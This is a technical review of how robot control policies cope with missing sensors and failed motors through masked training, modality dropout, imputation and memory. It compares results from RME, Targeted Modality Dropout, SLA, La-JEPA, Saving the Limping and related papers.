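Ordinary policies with working sensors had returns of 900–950 on Walker and 320–350 on Cassie. On Walker, zero-filling worked well when the missing sensor mattered little, but its worst return was 5 to 20 times lower than its best. Learned imputation had higher average and worst returns than zero-filling, but a lower best return. RME's average return stayed high on every task. On Cassie, zero-filling never produced a workable policy, and learned imputation performed much worse than RME.

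The Cassie simulation shows how imputation fails. The predictions were accurate for the first five to ten steps, but the error rose sharply around steps 15 to 20 as the robot struggled to keep its balance. It fell after about 250 steps, even though the predictor had been trained on a billion examples. Peri and colleagues suspect that the errors compound. A slightly wrong reading causes a slightly wrong step, which puts the robot in a position that is rare in the training data and makes the next prediction worse.

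In these tests only RME had been trained with missing sensors, so to make the comparison fairer, Peri and colleagues also used zero-filling and imputation while training the Walker policy. Both methods improved but remained well behind RME. Giving the imputation network 50 past states made no significant difference, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, helped only slightly. Zero-filling during training amounts to component dropout without a failure flag, so the remaining gap suggests that the flag helps, although RME's encoder also differs in other ways.

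The one exception was walking forwards and backwards, where the best returns of the filled-in policies equalled or exceeded RME's. The policies achieved these returns after losing the right-foot sensor, which the walker apparently does not need.

The Walker experiments also include ordinary dropout on hidden units. A drop rate of 0.2 made the policy more tolerant of missing sensors than plain zero-filling did, but at 0.5 the policy struggled to learn. Dropout did worse than RME at both rates.

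### One camera out of four

The robot-arm experiments separate the effect of masking from that of the encoder. The simulated robots had to pick up objects, stack cubes, and open drawers and doors. Their four image inputs were colour and depth images from a first-person and a third-person view. The table gives average success rates after the loss of one image input, except in the left-hand column, where the ordinary policy had all its inputs.

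| Task | Ordinary policy, nothing missing | RME | RME encoder without dropout | Reconstruction with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| PickYCB | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| StackCube | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| OpenDrawer | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| OpenDoor | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

RME succeeded 81% of the time on average across the five tasks. The same encoder trained without dropout succeeded 19% of the time, even though three of the four images were still available, so a network that can accept any number of inputs is not necessarily robust to losing one. Its worst result was 2%, on stacking cubes without the third-person depth image.

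Peri and colleagues also tested masking with a plain network in place of the transformer. The masked plain network did clearly better than the transformer without masking, but the full RME's success rate was on average 93% higher than the masked plain network's across three tasks. Masking was therefore essential in these tests, and the transformer made it considerably more effective.

The reconstruction method in the right-hand column trains with the same dropout but also has to rebuild the missing images from its internal state. In a harder test with only one image input and the body readings, RME kept about 70–80% of the performance achieved with no sensor failures, and its success rate was nearly twice that of the reconstruction method. Third-person views were more useful than first-person ones. Reconstruction may be wasted effort here, because a robot can often grasp a cube without knowing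 every pixel of the missing image.

### The trials on the real robot

In the physical trials, Peri and colleagues commanded Cassie to walk 2.43 metres at 0.25 metres per second, which should take about 9.7 seconds, and to turn a full circle in 24 seconds. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Encoders disabled | Walk, ordinary policy | Walk, masked policy | Turn, ordinary policy | Turn, masked policy |
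|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.1 | 25.0 | 25.1 |
| Left shin | fell | 9.3 | fell | 25.2 |
| Right shin | fell | 9.2 | fell | 25.4 |
| Left tarsus | 12 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Right tarsus | 13 | 8.1 | 32.5 | 26.9 |
| Both shins | fell | 8.7 | fell | 25.4 |
| All four | fell | 7.7 | fell | 25.4 |

The masked policy kept walking with all four encoders missing. The task was to follow a commanded speed, so a shorter walking time is not necessarily better. With every encoder working, the masked policy walked at 0.24 metres per second, close to the target. With all four missing, it walked at 0.32 metres per second, 27% too fast. Masking may therefore have preserved balance better than speed control. But each entry comes from only two trials, and some of the masked policy's walking times varied by more than a second.

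The failures were also mild. Besides having failure flags, Cassie kept the readings from all its motorised joints, because training never dropped the sensors that the robot's underlying controller needs. The policy could presumably infer much about the position of the shins from those readings. The trials show that a policy can do without four sensors that it would otherwise depend on, but they provide little evidence of what happens when a motor's own encoder fails.

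RME increased training time by 72% on average. Most of that increase comes from Walker, where training took 3.1 hours instead of 1. Without Walker, the average increase is 27%. Training time rose only from 70 to 70.1 hours for Cassie, but from 13 to 20 hours for picking up a cube.

### Filling in, remembering, or doing without

The error from filling in a missing reading depends largely on how long the sensor has been gone. Suppose a reading has mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of $0.95^k$ with its value $k$ steps earlier. If the last reading came $k$ steps ago, holding that value gives an expected squared error of $2(1-0.95^k)$. The best linear guess, $0.95^k$ times the last value, gives $1-0.95^{2k}$, and filling in the mean always gives 1.

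| Steps since the last reading | Hold the last value | Best guess from it | Fill in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 14 | 1.02 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.85 | 0.99 | 1 |

Holding the last value works very well for short gaps, but from the 14th step on it is worse than ignoring the sensor. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) reports an example of short gaps in supervised learning. With half of all values missing at random, zero-filling raised the prediction error of a recurrent network by 57% and that of a transformer by 85%. Repeating the last value removed almost all the harm for both. When half the values are missing independently, the latest available reading is only one step old on average, but after an encoder fails permanently, its last reading gets older with every step.

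A policy with memory can in principle do better than hold the last reading, because it can also account for its own movements. *MEMBOT* (Noronha and Liang, 2025) tested such a policy on robot-arm tasks in which the whole observation vanished at random steps, so no other sensor could help. Its memory module learns first from demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning. The table compares the policy's success rates, in per cent, with those of a policy without memory.

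| Task | Policy | All observations | 80% of observations | 50% of observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | With memory | 54 | 58 | 62 |
| Close a drawer | Without memory | 64 | 55 | 37 |
| Press a handle | With memory | 82 | 62 | 7 |
| Press a handle | Without memory | 39 | 20 | 1 |
| Slide a plate | With memory | 95 | 45 | 9 |
| Slide a plate | Without memory | 46 | 24 | 1 |

Noronha and Liang report in their abstract that their method keeps up to 80% of peak performance with half the observations, but only the drawer-closing results support this. In that task, the memory policy did slightly better with fewer observations, perhaps because a robot can close a drawer almost blindly. In the other two tasks, it lost about 90% of its success, and the policy without memory lost only slightly more. With 80% of observations in the plate-sliding task, the memory policy kept 47% of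 its full score, compared with 51% for the policy without memory. Memory mostly raised scores when no observations were missing. Noronha and Liang did not compare their method with repeating the last observation, the obvious baseline for such short gaps.

*From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) reports a milder decline in a system of several agents with a recurrent world model, a network that predicts how the environment will develop. When one agent lost its audio at half of all steps, success fell from 91.4% to 85.2%. In a version that joins the inputs into one long vector, success fell to 30.9%. The paper attributes the smaller drop to the model's memory, but the two versions also combine their inputs differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory. The agent also kept its other inputs, unlike the robot arms in MEMBOT.

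A policy trained without a sensor can learn to allow for the range of values the missing reading might take, which can be safer than relying on even a good prediction. Suppose a robot with a broken height sensor faces a step that is equally likely to be 0 or 20 centimetres high. The average is 10 centimetres, and a policy that treats this as the true height will lift its foot too little and trip half the time. A policy trained without the sensor can learn to lift its foot above 20 centimetres every time, which wastes some effort but prevents the trip.

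Filling in therefore suits brief gaps in slowly changing signals, and is sometimes the only option when nobody can retrain the policy. Memory should help most when readings are intermittent, or when the policy must infer something that a single observation does not show, such as speed from successive positions. For permanent failures, masked training should work best if the remaining sensors provide enough information. The methods also combine well. Cassie's policy was a recurrent network, so memory as well as masking may have helped it succeed with missing encoders.

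### Failures that nobody announces

RME depends on correct failure flags. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* corrupts sensors without telling the agent, and tries to identify the corrupted ones with a world model. The model predicts its next internal state from the past alone, then estimates the same state using the new sensor readings. Surprise is the KL divergence between the two results. When it is unusually high, the agent looks for the set of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the rest.

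Here, component dropout removes random sensors during training so that the world model does not treat a missing sensor as an anomaly, as an ordinary model would. The agent can then safely switch off sensors identified as unreliable. Seven sensors give 127 sets to consider, but a faster search that checks only some of them did about as well as checking them all.

The researchers tested the method in a driving simulator with up to five corrupted sensors. As more sensors failed, an ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below. RME's results varied less, but it remained sensitive to glare and delayed images. RME was not designed for this test, which did not supply the flags it needs. The surprise-based agent did best overall, and its score declined only slightly in most conditions. Delayed images hurt every method, perhaps because an old image still looks plausible.

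At least one sensor always stayed clean in these tests, and four of the seven inputs were versions of the same bird's-eye map, so the agent had a lot of redundant information. The agent also cannot use surprise alone to tell a broken sensor from an unexpected event. If a child runs into the road, the camera that shows the child may be the most surprising sensor, and the agent might ignore it.

*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov et al., 2026) used masking without flags on a real machine. Its policy controls the shape of the plasma in DIII-D, a tokamak (a ring-shaped fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields). The policy reads 114 magnetic sensors and was trained in simulation with an off-policy algorithm. During training, each sensor is dropped with probability 0.3 for a whole episode. The sensor's average value replaces its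 reading, so the policy has to infer from the pattern of readings which sensors are missing. The critic also receives noise-free readings and the true error in the plasma's shape.

In simulation, the policy was run without the sensors that had been broken during experiments at DIII-D. It performed nearly as well as an oracle, a second policy trained with exactly those sensors missing, so by the test described earlier, little of the remaining loss was avoidable. The policy then carried out two changes of plasma shape on the real machine.

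The policy did not need flags for broken sensors, but engineers still had to find those sensors and neutralise their readings. They inspected the sensors before each experimental run and fixed the mask for the whole run. The trials therefore do not show how the policy would respond to a sensor that failed halfway through a run or sent false values.

Flags are probably less necessary with this many sensors, because many of the sensors measure overlapping parts of the same magnetic field. The large number of sensors also narrows the range of damage seen in training, as it does in a large layer of hidden units. A mask usually removes between 24 and 44 of the 114 sensors, so the policy almost never trains with only a few missing.

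### Missing readings and noisy readings

Researchers often test noise and missing sensors together, as in the 2017 driving study, but success with one may not be evidence of success with the other. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) tests them separately on supervised classifiers that detect events in earthquake, borehole and machine-vibration recordings. Each classifier has eight input channels, and Kurosawa trained all of them with the same sensor dropout at a rate of 0.2. Three are standard designs. The fourth, CEPHALON, has eight parallel branches and three output units that can replace one another.

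Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random recording with an event above a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −2.5 decibels, the noise has about 1.8 times as much power as the signal.

| Detector | Nothing wrong | 4 of 8 sensors lost | 7 of 8 sensors lost | Noise at −2.5 decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | 0.572 |
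| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | 0.532 |
| Small transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | 0.805 |
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.939 |

The two convolutional networks performed almost as well after losing half their sensors but did little better than guessing under noise. CEPHALON performed well under noise but did worst with a single sensor left. A detector's rank in one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

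In the ablations, CEPHALON's score with four sensors lost fell from 0.982 to 0.741 when it was trained without sensor dropout, as one would expect. Its score under even stronger noise, at −5 decibels, also fell, from 0.899 to 0.603. Switching off all but one branch and one output unit lowered the noise score only to 0.853. Kurosawa concludes that the training method matters more for noise tolerance than the spare branches do.

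That conclusion holds for CEPHALON, but the convolutional networks had the same training and still failed under noise. Sensor dropout seems to help against noise only when combined with some other feature of the network, which the experiment does not identify. The repeated runs also vary only the test noise, so they do not show how much the scores would change if Kurosawa trained the networks again.

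The difference between missing and noisy sensors may be even larger for a control policy. The policy can ignore a sensor that is flagged as missing, but when every sensor is noisy, it has to average readings over time or across sensors, and training with masks gives it no direct practice at that. A robot that must keep working with either a dead encoder or a noisy one needs to be trained on both problems and tested on each separately.

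## Which component to drop, and how often

Most of the methods so far draw their masks without considering how much the policy depends on each component. They may drop a main camera and a minor joint encoder equally often, even though losing the camera does far more harm. Masked training maximises the average return over the masks it draws, so changing how they are drawn changes which failures the policy is trained for.

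### Ways to draw a mask

The table shows how often a policy with seven sensors would train with different amounts of damage under four rules.

| How training draws the mask | None missing | One | Two | Three or four | Five or six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor independently, drop rate 0.2 | 21% | 37% | 28% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Any of the 127 sets that keep a sensor, equally likely | 0.8% | 5.5% | 17% | 55% | 22% |
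| A random number missing, from 0 to 6 | 14% | 14% | 14% | 29% | 29% |
| One chosen sensor, drop rate 0.6 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RME's sampling is close to the random-number rule. A rule that drops only one sensor at a time never trains the policy on two sensors failing at once, no matter how often it drops one.

*Increasing the Robustness of Model Predictions to Missing Sensors in Earth Observation* (Mena, Arenas and Dengel, 2024) compares dropping each sensor independently with choosing among all subsets of sensors with equal probability. The models are supervised predictors that use satellite and weather data. The best independent drop rate varied by task: it was 60% for recognising crops, 25% for estimating vegetation moisture and 45% for estimating air pollution. Choosing subsets with equal probability requires no drop rate and performed about as well as a typical choice of rate.

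Both rules made predictions worse when every sensor worked. On air pollution, a model trained without sensor dropout explained 92% of the variance, compared with 53% for independent masks and 50% for the equal draw. Mena and colleagues suspect that the models learned mainly to handle missing data because the complete set of sensors is only one of many combinations. With three sensors, an equal draw selects the complete set one time in seven.

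The drop rate can also change during training. A rising schedule lets the network learn the basic task before any components are dropped. *AMB-DSGDN* (2026), an emotion-recognition system, starts modality dropout only once training is stable. A falling schedule gives the network a final period with all its inputs, which should help nominal performance but leaves time for the network to become dependent on particular inputs again.

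### Dropping the strongest part

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, argue that a strong input can stop a classifier from learning to use a weaker one. Once the sound of a video gives the right answer, the error is small and the network has little reason to improve its use of the picture. Their method estimates how much probability each modality alone would give to the correct label. If $r_m$ is the average ratio of modality $m$'s figure to those of the others, its drop rate is

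$$p_m=\begin{cases}p_{\text{base}}\,\bigl(1+\lambda\tanh(r_m-1)\bigr) & \text{if } r_m>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The method drops only modalities that are ahead of the others, and it drops them more often when their lead is larger. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 75.1% at recognising emotions from voices and faces, and from 52.7% to 54.1% on a large set of sound events. Both modalities were present in these tests, so the scores show better use of the weaker input but don't measure robustness to losing the stronger one.

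Adapting the dropout rate may add little to the benefit of dropping modalities at a fixed rate. *Modality-Balanced Collaborative Distillation for Multi-Modal Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that a classifier using motion and sound averaged 57.4% accuracy without modality dropout, 58.9% with a fixed rate of 0.5 and 59.5% with an adaptive rate. The scores that were averaged have uncertainties of up to 1.8 points.

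*Quality-Aware Multimodal Fusion Reveals Implicit Identity in Valence-Arousal Features* (2026) does the opposite and drops the less reliable modality more often. That makes sense if the poor signal is also the one most likely to disappear. One reason to drop the strong modality instead is to develop a substitute for it.

In the earlier example with one exact and one noisy signal, a policy trained with each signal dropped half the time has a squared error of 0.76 when it loses the exact one. Dropping only the exact signal half the time reduces this to 0.56, close to the unavoidable 0.50, and raises the error of the intact policy only from 0.20 to 0.22. But losing the noisy signal now leaves an error of 0.44 instead of 0.33, because the policy never trained without it.

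### Targeted Modality Dropout

*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura et al., 2026) applied this idea to a two-armed robot. The policy converts images from three cameras, the currents in the arm motors and a written instruction into tokens. A transformer uses these tokens to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of actions planned from one set of observations.

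The method estimates the policy's dependence on a modality by its share of the attention:

$$d_m=\frac{\text{attention to the tokens of modality } m}{\text{attention to all tokens}},$$

averaged over the layers and attention heads of the part that generates actions. Each training step then works as follows.

1. Take the modality that had the largest share $d_m$ at the previous step.
2. In each training example, set all of that modality's tokens to zero with probability $p_t$.
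3. Run the policy on the masked examples and calculate the new shares.
4. Update the weights to reduce the imitation error minus $\lambda H(d)$, where $H(d)=-\sum_m d_m\ln d_m$ and $\lambda=0.001$.

The entropy $H(d)$ is largest when each of the three modalities receives a third of the attention, so the last step rewards an even spread. The drop rate $p_t$ starts at zero, reaches 0.6 by step 60,000, and falls back to zero between steps 240,000 and 300,000.

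Shikada and colleagues compared this policy with one trained normally and one that dropped a randomly chosen modality on each step. To simulate intermittent vision loss, they blanked all three cameras in a random 10% of action chunks. The table gives successes out of five trials per task.

| Task | Ordinary, all inputs | Targeted, all inputs | Random, all inputs | Ordinary, vision loss | Targeted, vision loss |
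|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand up a bottle | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Close a zipper | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a zipper | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fold a towel | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Throw away rubbish | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pull out a plug | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Total out of 30 | 14 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 15 |

If the ordinary and targeted policies were equally good under vision loss, a gap as wide as 2 against 15 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. The targeted policy also moved more smoothly. When a chunk planned without vision arrived, the targeted policy's commands jumped by 2.3 times the usual amount, compared with 3.1 times for the ordinary policy.

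Five trials are much weaker evidence about a single task. A policy with a constant success rate of 80% succeeds in all five trials a third of the time and in three or fewer a quarter of the time, so the apparent improvement at pulling out the plug without reliable vision could easily be chance. The drop in performance on the zipper task may be real. The targeted policy failed to grasp the small tab in all five trials with working cameras, and Shikada and colleagues think relying less on vision may have made precise grasping harder, though this is unproven.

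### Did targeting make the difference?

The experiment does not show that targeted dropout is more robust than random dropout. Shikada and colleagues did not test the policy trained with random dropout under vision loss, since it already failed with all its inputs. They also trained that policy without the entropy term, so the comparison changes two things, as they acknowledge.

The attention measurements suggest that the entropy term had a large effect. Before dropout began, the entropy term alone had brought the shares of attention on language, vision and motor currents to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.34. Dropout then pushed vision down to 0.19, but all three shares returned to their earlier values when the drop rate went back to zero. In the random policy, which had no entropy term, vision finished at 0.95. The lasting difference in attention may therefore come entirely from the entropy term, even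 if the robustness comes from practice with blank images.

The two methods also dropped different amounts of each modality. The targeted method chose vision in 51% of steps and language in 5%. At the peak rate of 0.6, about 31% of examples had no images and 3% had no instruction, compared with 20% each under random selection. A fixed rule that dropped vision 31% of the time might have worked just as well. Testing the explanation would take at least three more policies: targeted dropout without the entropy term, random dropout with it, and the entropy term with no dropout.

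The random policy's poor score is puzzling. Its attention ended up concentrated on vision, like the ordinary policy's, yet it succeeded in 4 trials, compared with 14 for the ordinary policy. Random masking of sensors worked well for Peri and colleagues, so the poor score may be due more to this particular policy or schedule than to random masking in general.

The vision loss in these trials was also brief. Each chunk had a 10% chance of being blind, so both chunks in a given consecutive pair were blind only 1% of the time. A policy that can get through one blind chunk might still fail if the camera stops working altogether.

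### Attention as a measure of reliance

A token's effect on a policy's output depends on both how much attention it receives and what it contributes. If a policy gives 90% of its attention to image tokens whose contributions have size 0.1, and 10% to motor tokens whose contributions have size 2, the image tokens add 0.09 to the result and the motor tokens add 0.2. Attention shares can also mislead when one input has more tokens than the others. A network that attends equally to 90 image tokens and 10 other tokens would appear to depend on vision for 90% of its decisions.

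In the targeted policy, an earlier layer mixes the language and image tokens, so attention to a "language" token may be attention to visual information. Once training rewards even attention, the network can also earn the reward by spreading its attention while shrinking some tokens' contributions. Balanced attention is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would behave if the camera failed.

Intervention gives better evidence. *VLA-Trace* (2026) blocks the attention from a robot policy's actions to one modality and measures the effect on the predicted actions. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) reruns the whole task. It divides each episode into phases, replaces one or more modalities with an average input during some phases, and records whether the robot still succeeds. It then uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the combinations of phase and modality.

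In 25 of 30 simulated tasks, the most important modality changed from one phase to the next. In one group of tasks, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and joint readings became more important later. The targeted method hides these changes because it uses a single ranking for a batch of mixed moments. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (2026) likewise reports that joint readings suppress the use of vision mainly when the robot switches from one motion to another. Its method weakens the training signal for joint readings in those phases without dropping anything.

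Kim and Park also tested their rankings by removing the top-ranked inputs and measuring how much success fell. Their method scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a ranking by the immediate change in action and 0.28 for a random one. They did not test attention. Removing one input at a time scored 0.78, which is not clearly worse, and requires far fewer episodes. With five phases and four modalities, it requires about 20 episodes per task, while the full method's 128 random orders require 2,688.

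### The drop-rate sweep in SLA

In *SLA*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use dropout for another purpose. Their policy receives images and the robot's arm position, and it can learn to pick its next movement from the arm position by following a memorised demonstration. This shortcut fails when an object has moved, so they discourage it by omitting the arm position from a random share of training examples.

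The same pretrained policy was fine-tuned at five drop rates and tested on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. All the fine-tuning demonstrations came from clean scenes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Drop rate for arm position | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.5 | 20.7 | 38.1 |
| 25% | 86.0 | 72.3 | 79.2 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 41.3 | 53.9 |
| 75% | 72.1 | 51.6 | 61.9 |
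| 100% | 62.4 | 50.9 | 56.7 |

A dropout rate of 25% more than doubled the average score, but the rest of the pattern is hard to explain. A rate of 75% scored 8 points higher than 50%, the opposite of what we would expect if too much dropout were harmful. Each score comes from 5,000 trials, so luck in the test episodes cannot explain the gap. It could still be due to luck in training, because no repeated training runs are reported for the sweep.

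The row without dropout also looks unusually weak. Li and colleagues list an average of 58.3% for $\pi_{0.5}$, the published policy they started from, and their own policy without state dropout scores 20 points lower. Some of the gain at 25% may therefore come from comparing against a bad run. Pretraining also included state dropout, so even the policy in this row was trained with some.

None of these tests removed the arm position. In normal use, SLA's dropout is off and the policy receives every input, so the gain in randomised scenes measures how well the policy handles new surroundings. This is a separate ability from working without the arm position, and a policy could have either one without the other. For example, it could improve in new surroundings by using vision more and still fail without its arm position.

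### Camera and joint dropout in La-JEPA

In *LA-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) used much lower rates. They dropped eligible cameras with probability 0.1, always keeping at least one view, and dropped the robot's joint and gripper readings with the same probability. They then retrained their smallest policy without each kind of dropout. LIBERO-Plus is a version of the LIBERO robot tasks with altered viewpoints, lighting, layouts and sensor noise. The table's other two columns use the same 50 tasks as SLA, and all figures are success rates in per cent.

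| Training | LIBERO-Plus | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 79.5 | 85.6 | 33.1 |
| Without camera dropout | 75.5 | 85.0 | 35.9 |
| Without joint-reading dropout | 78.6 | 84.8 | 31.9 |

Camera dropout added 4 points on LIBERO-Plus, with a 95% interval of 3.2 to 4.8. That interval accounts only for the choice of test episodes, because each ablated policy was trained only once. Three training runs of the complete method varied by 0.4 points on LIBERO-Plus, so the camera benefit is probably real, but the 1-point benefit of dropping joint readings is less certain. In randomised scenes the runs varied by 2.2 points, and Clémente and colleagues do not consider it established that camera dropout does harm there. They did not search for the best drop rates.

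The benefit of dropout also depends on the rest of the training method. In an earlier version of the policy, camera dropout raised success in randomised scenes by 7.1 points, and dropping joint readings raised it by 4.2. Neither benefit appears in the final version, which also trains on altered images. On LIBERO-Plus tasks with a changed viewpoint, applying dropout to either camera instead of only the wrist camera raised success from 11% to 44%, but a policy that also trained on altered images reached 75%. Dropout and image alteration seem to provide some of the same protection against changed scenes.

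On the same 50 tasks, dropping the robot's own readings improved the average by 41 points in SLA and by about 1 point in La-JEPA. The policies, dropout rates and training data all differ, so neither figure is a good estimate for a new robot.

The effect of dropout also depended on the rest of training in *LEAP* (2026), whose policies learn to reconstruct the scene's geometry as well as to act. Removing wrist-camera dropout reduced one policy's success rate from 76.6% to 55.2%. With dropout but without matching the geometry target to the visible views, the rate was 62.0%, so most of the gain required both.

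La-JEPA's tests, like SLA's, leave every input connected, so they do not measure what happens when a camera breaks. They support using small amounts of modality dropout to help a policy handle unfamiliar scenes.

### When the policy gathers its own data

Targeted Modality Dropout, SLA and La-JEPA all train policies by imitation. The policy has to copy the movements of a demonstrator who could see, even when its own images are blank. It might do better to slow down or feel for the object, but the demonstrations don't include that behaviour. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can discover it, because it is rewarded for succeeding without the camera.

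Imitation training also hides how much a missing input matters. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy trained without arm positions predicted recorded movements about as accurately as the full policy, but when it controlled the robot, it succeeded in only 18% of one group of tasks and 2% of another. When started from failed attempts just before the grasp, the full policy rescued 94% of them, while the policy without arm positions rescued about 6%. A reinforcement learning policy trained without the same input would have encountered those failed grasps during training and could have learned from them.

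Removing an input does not always harm a policy. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that removing arm positions raised success on real robots from 0 to 85% when objects changed height. Those policies used wide-angle wrist cameras and moved relative to the hand's current position, so they needed the missing information less.

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm could choose which components to drop without an attention mechanism. If each episode uses the same mask throughout, the algorithm can estimate a component's contribution by comparing the average return of episodes with and without it. The component with the largest effect is not necessarily the best target, because if a motor is irreplaceable, dropping it more often only produces more failed episodes. It makes more sense to target a component if a policy trained specifically for its loss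 could perform much better without it than the current policy does.

The drop-rate schedule probably matters more too. A robot that loses its main sensor before it has learned to stand will fall and collect little useful experience, so raising the rate as the policy improves should help. Ending at a rate of zero is riskier, because a policy that must survive lasting failures should train with some components masked until the end. In an off-policy algorithm, stored experience will also reflect old drop rates for a while after the rate changes.

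### Setting the rate from expected failures

If a designer knows how often each combination of components will fail, the natural objective is the average return over those combinations, weighted by how often each occurs. Training at the real failure rates is inefficient when failures are rare. With seven sensors that each fail in 1% of missions, 93% of training episodes would have nothing missing, and a given sensor would be the only one missing in 0.9%. Dropping each sensor in 20% of episodes instead would raise that 0.9% to 5.2%.

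The designer can train at the higher rate and weight each episode by its real probability divided by its training probability. Intact episodes then get a weight of 4.4, and episodes with one particular sensor missing get a weight of 0.18. The policy gets more varied practice, and the objective still matches the expected failures. Without the weights, training sacrifices more performance on intact episodes than the failures justify.

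The other approach is to train at several dropout rates and compare the results. The invented scores below show how the best rate changes with the chance $f$ that a mission includes a failure.

| Drop rate | Return, intact | Return, one sensor missing | Average at $f=1\%$ | Average at $f=5\%$ | Average at $f=20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 60 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 91.2 |
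| 0.2 | 97 | 75 | 96.8 | 95.9 | 92.6 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 82 | 89.9 | 89.6 | 88.4 |

When failures affect 1% of missions, the best policy is trained without dropout. At 5% the best dropout rate is 0.1, and at 20% it is 0.2. In general, if a fraction $f$ of missions have failures, a policy that scores $c$ points lower when intact and $g$ points higher after a failure is better on average if $fg>(1-f)c$. Raising the dropout rate from 0 to 0.1 lowers the intact score by 1 point and raises the score after a failure by 40, so it improves the average when failures affect more than about 2.4% of missions. If a fall also causes damage equivalent to 300 points, and dropout prevents the fall, the threshold drops to about 0.3%.

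The masks should also match how the hardware fails. Three cameras that share a power supply should share one mask value, as in Targeted Modality Dropout. La-JEPA's rule always keeps one view, so its policy is never trained with every view missing. A single training run can be misleading, as the uneven results in SLA suggest, so the designer should train several policies at each promising rate before choosing one.

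## Policies trained to lose joints and motors

Losing a motor, unlike losing a sensor, changes what the robot's body can do, so the best action can change even when the policy knows the robot's state exactly. For example, a trotting four-legged robot stands on two diagonally opposite feet while it swings the other two. If one knee can no longer hold weight, half of the robot's steps leave it on a single working leg, so it needs a different gait.

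The right gait depends on how the joint has failed. A limp joint produces no torque, so it swings freely and gives way under load. A locked joint stays near one angle, but it can still hold the body up, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Saving the Limping*. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) simulates partial locking by shrinking a joint's range of motion. A weakened motor still moves the joint, but with less torque. You, Shamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation*, write this as a scaled torque limit:

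$$|\tau_i|\le\rho_i\,\tau_i^{\max},\qquad 0\le\rho_i\le 1.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the torque of motor $i$ and $\tau_i^{\max}$ is its normal limit. The motor is healthy when $\rho_i=1$, and the joint is limp when $\rho_i=0$.

Other papers scale the torque or the policy's action instead of the torque limit, and the effects differ. Suppose a motor has a limit of 20 newton-metres and a factor of 0.5. If the limit is scaled, a command for 8 newton-metres still produces 8, but no command produces more than 10. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the torque itself, so a command for 8 produces 4. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) multiplies the policy's action. If the action is a torque command, this also halves the torque. On the four-legged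 Go2 and the two-legged Cassie, however, the action sets how far a joint's target angle lies from its default angle, so the factor halves the requested movement but leaves the motor at full strength. At a factor of 0, the motor holds the joint at its default angle, which is closer to a locked joint than to a limp one.

### Random locking in Saving the Limping

Liu and colleagues used simulated episodes to train a policy for the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints.

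1. Draw a random failure time, one of the 12 joints and a random tolerance.
2. At the failure time, restrict the joint to a narrow range around its current angle until the episode ends.
3. Give a teacher network the number of the failed joint, together with the terrain and other facts that only the simulator knows. The teacher condenses them into eight numbers for the policy.
4. Train a student network to estimate the same eight numbers from the last 50 observations, about one second of movement.
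5. Let the policy use the teacher's numbers at first, then a mixture, and only the student's numbers from the midpoint of training.

Because the joint locks at its current angle, the policy practises with legs stuck at many angles. The gradual handover also lets the policy adapt to the student's errors by reinforcement learning. The reward was much lower when Liu and colleagues trained the teacher first and then the student separately, with the same total number of simulation steps.

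The tests ran the finished policies on simulated slopes and obstacles for up to 20 seconds after a joint locked. The ordinary policy stayed up for 45% of that time on average and the fault-trained policy for 57%. The gap between the medians was larger, with 21% for the ordinary policy and 59% for the fault-trained one. But a quarter of the robots with the fault-trained policy still fell within about 2.2 seconds, compared with 1 second for the ordinary policy.

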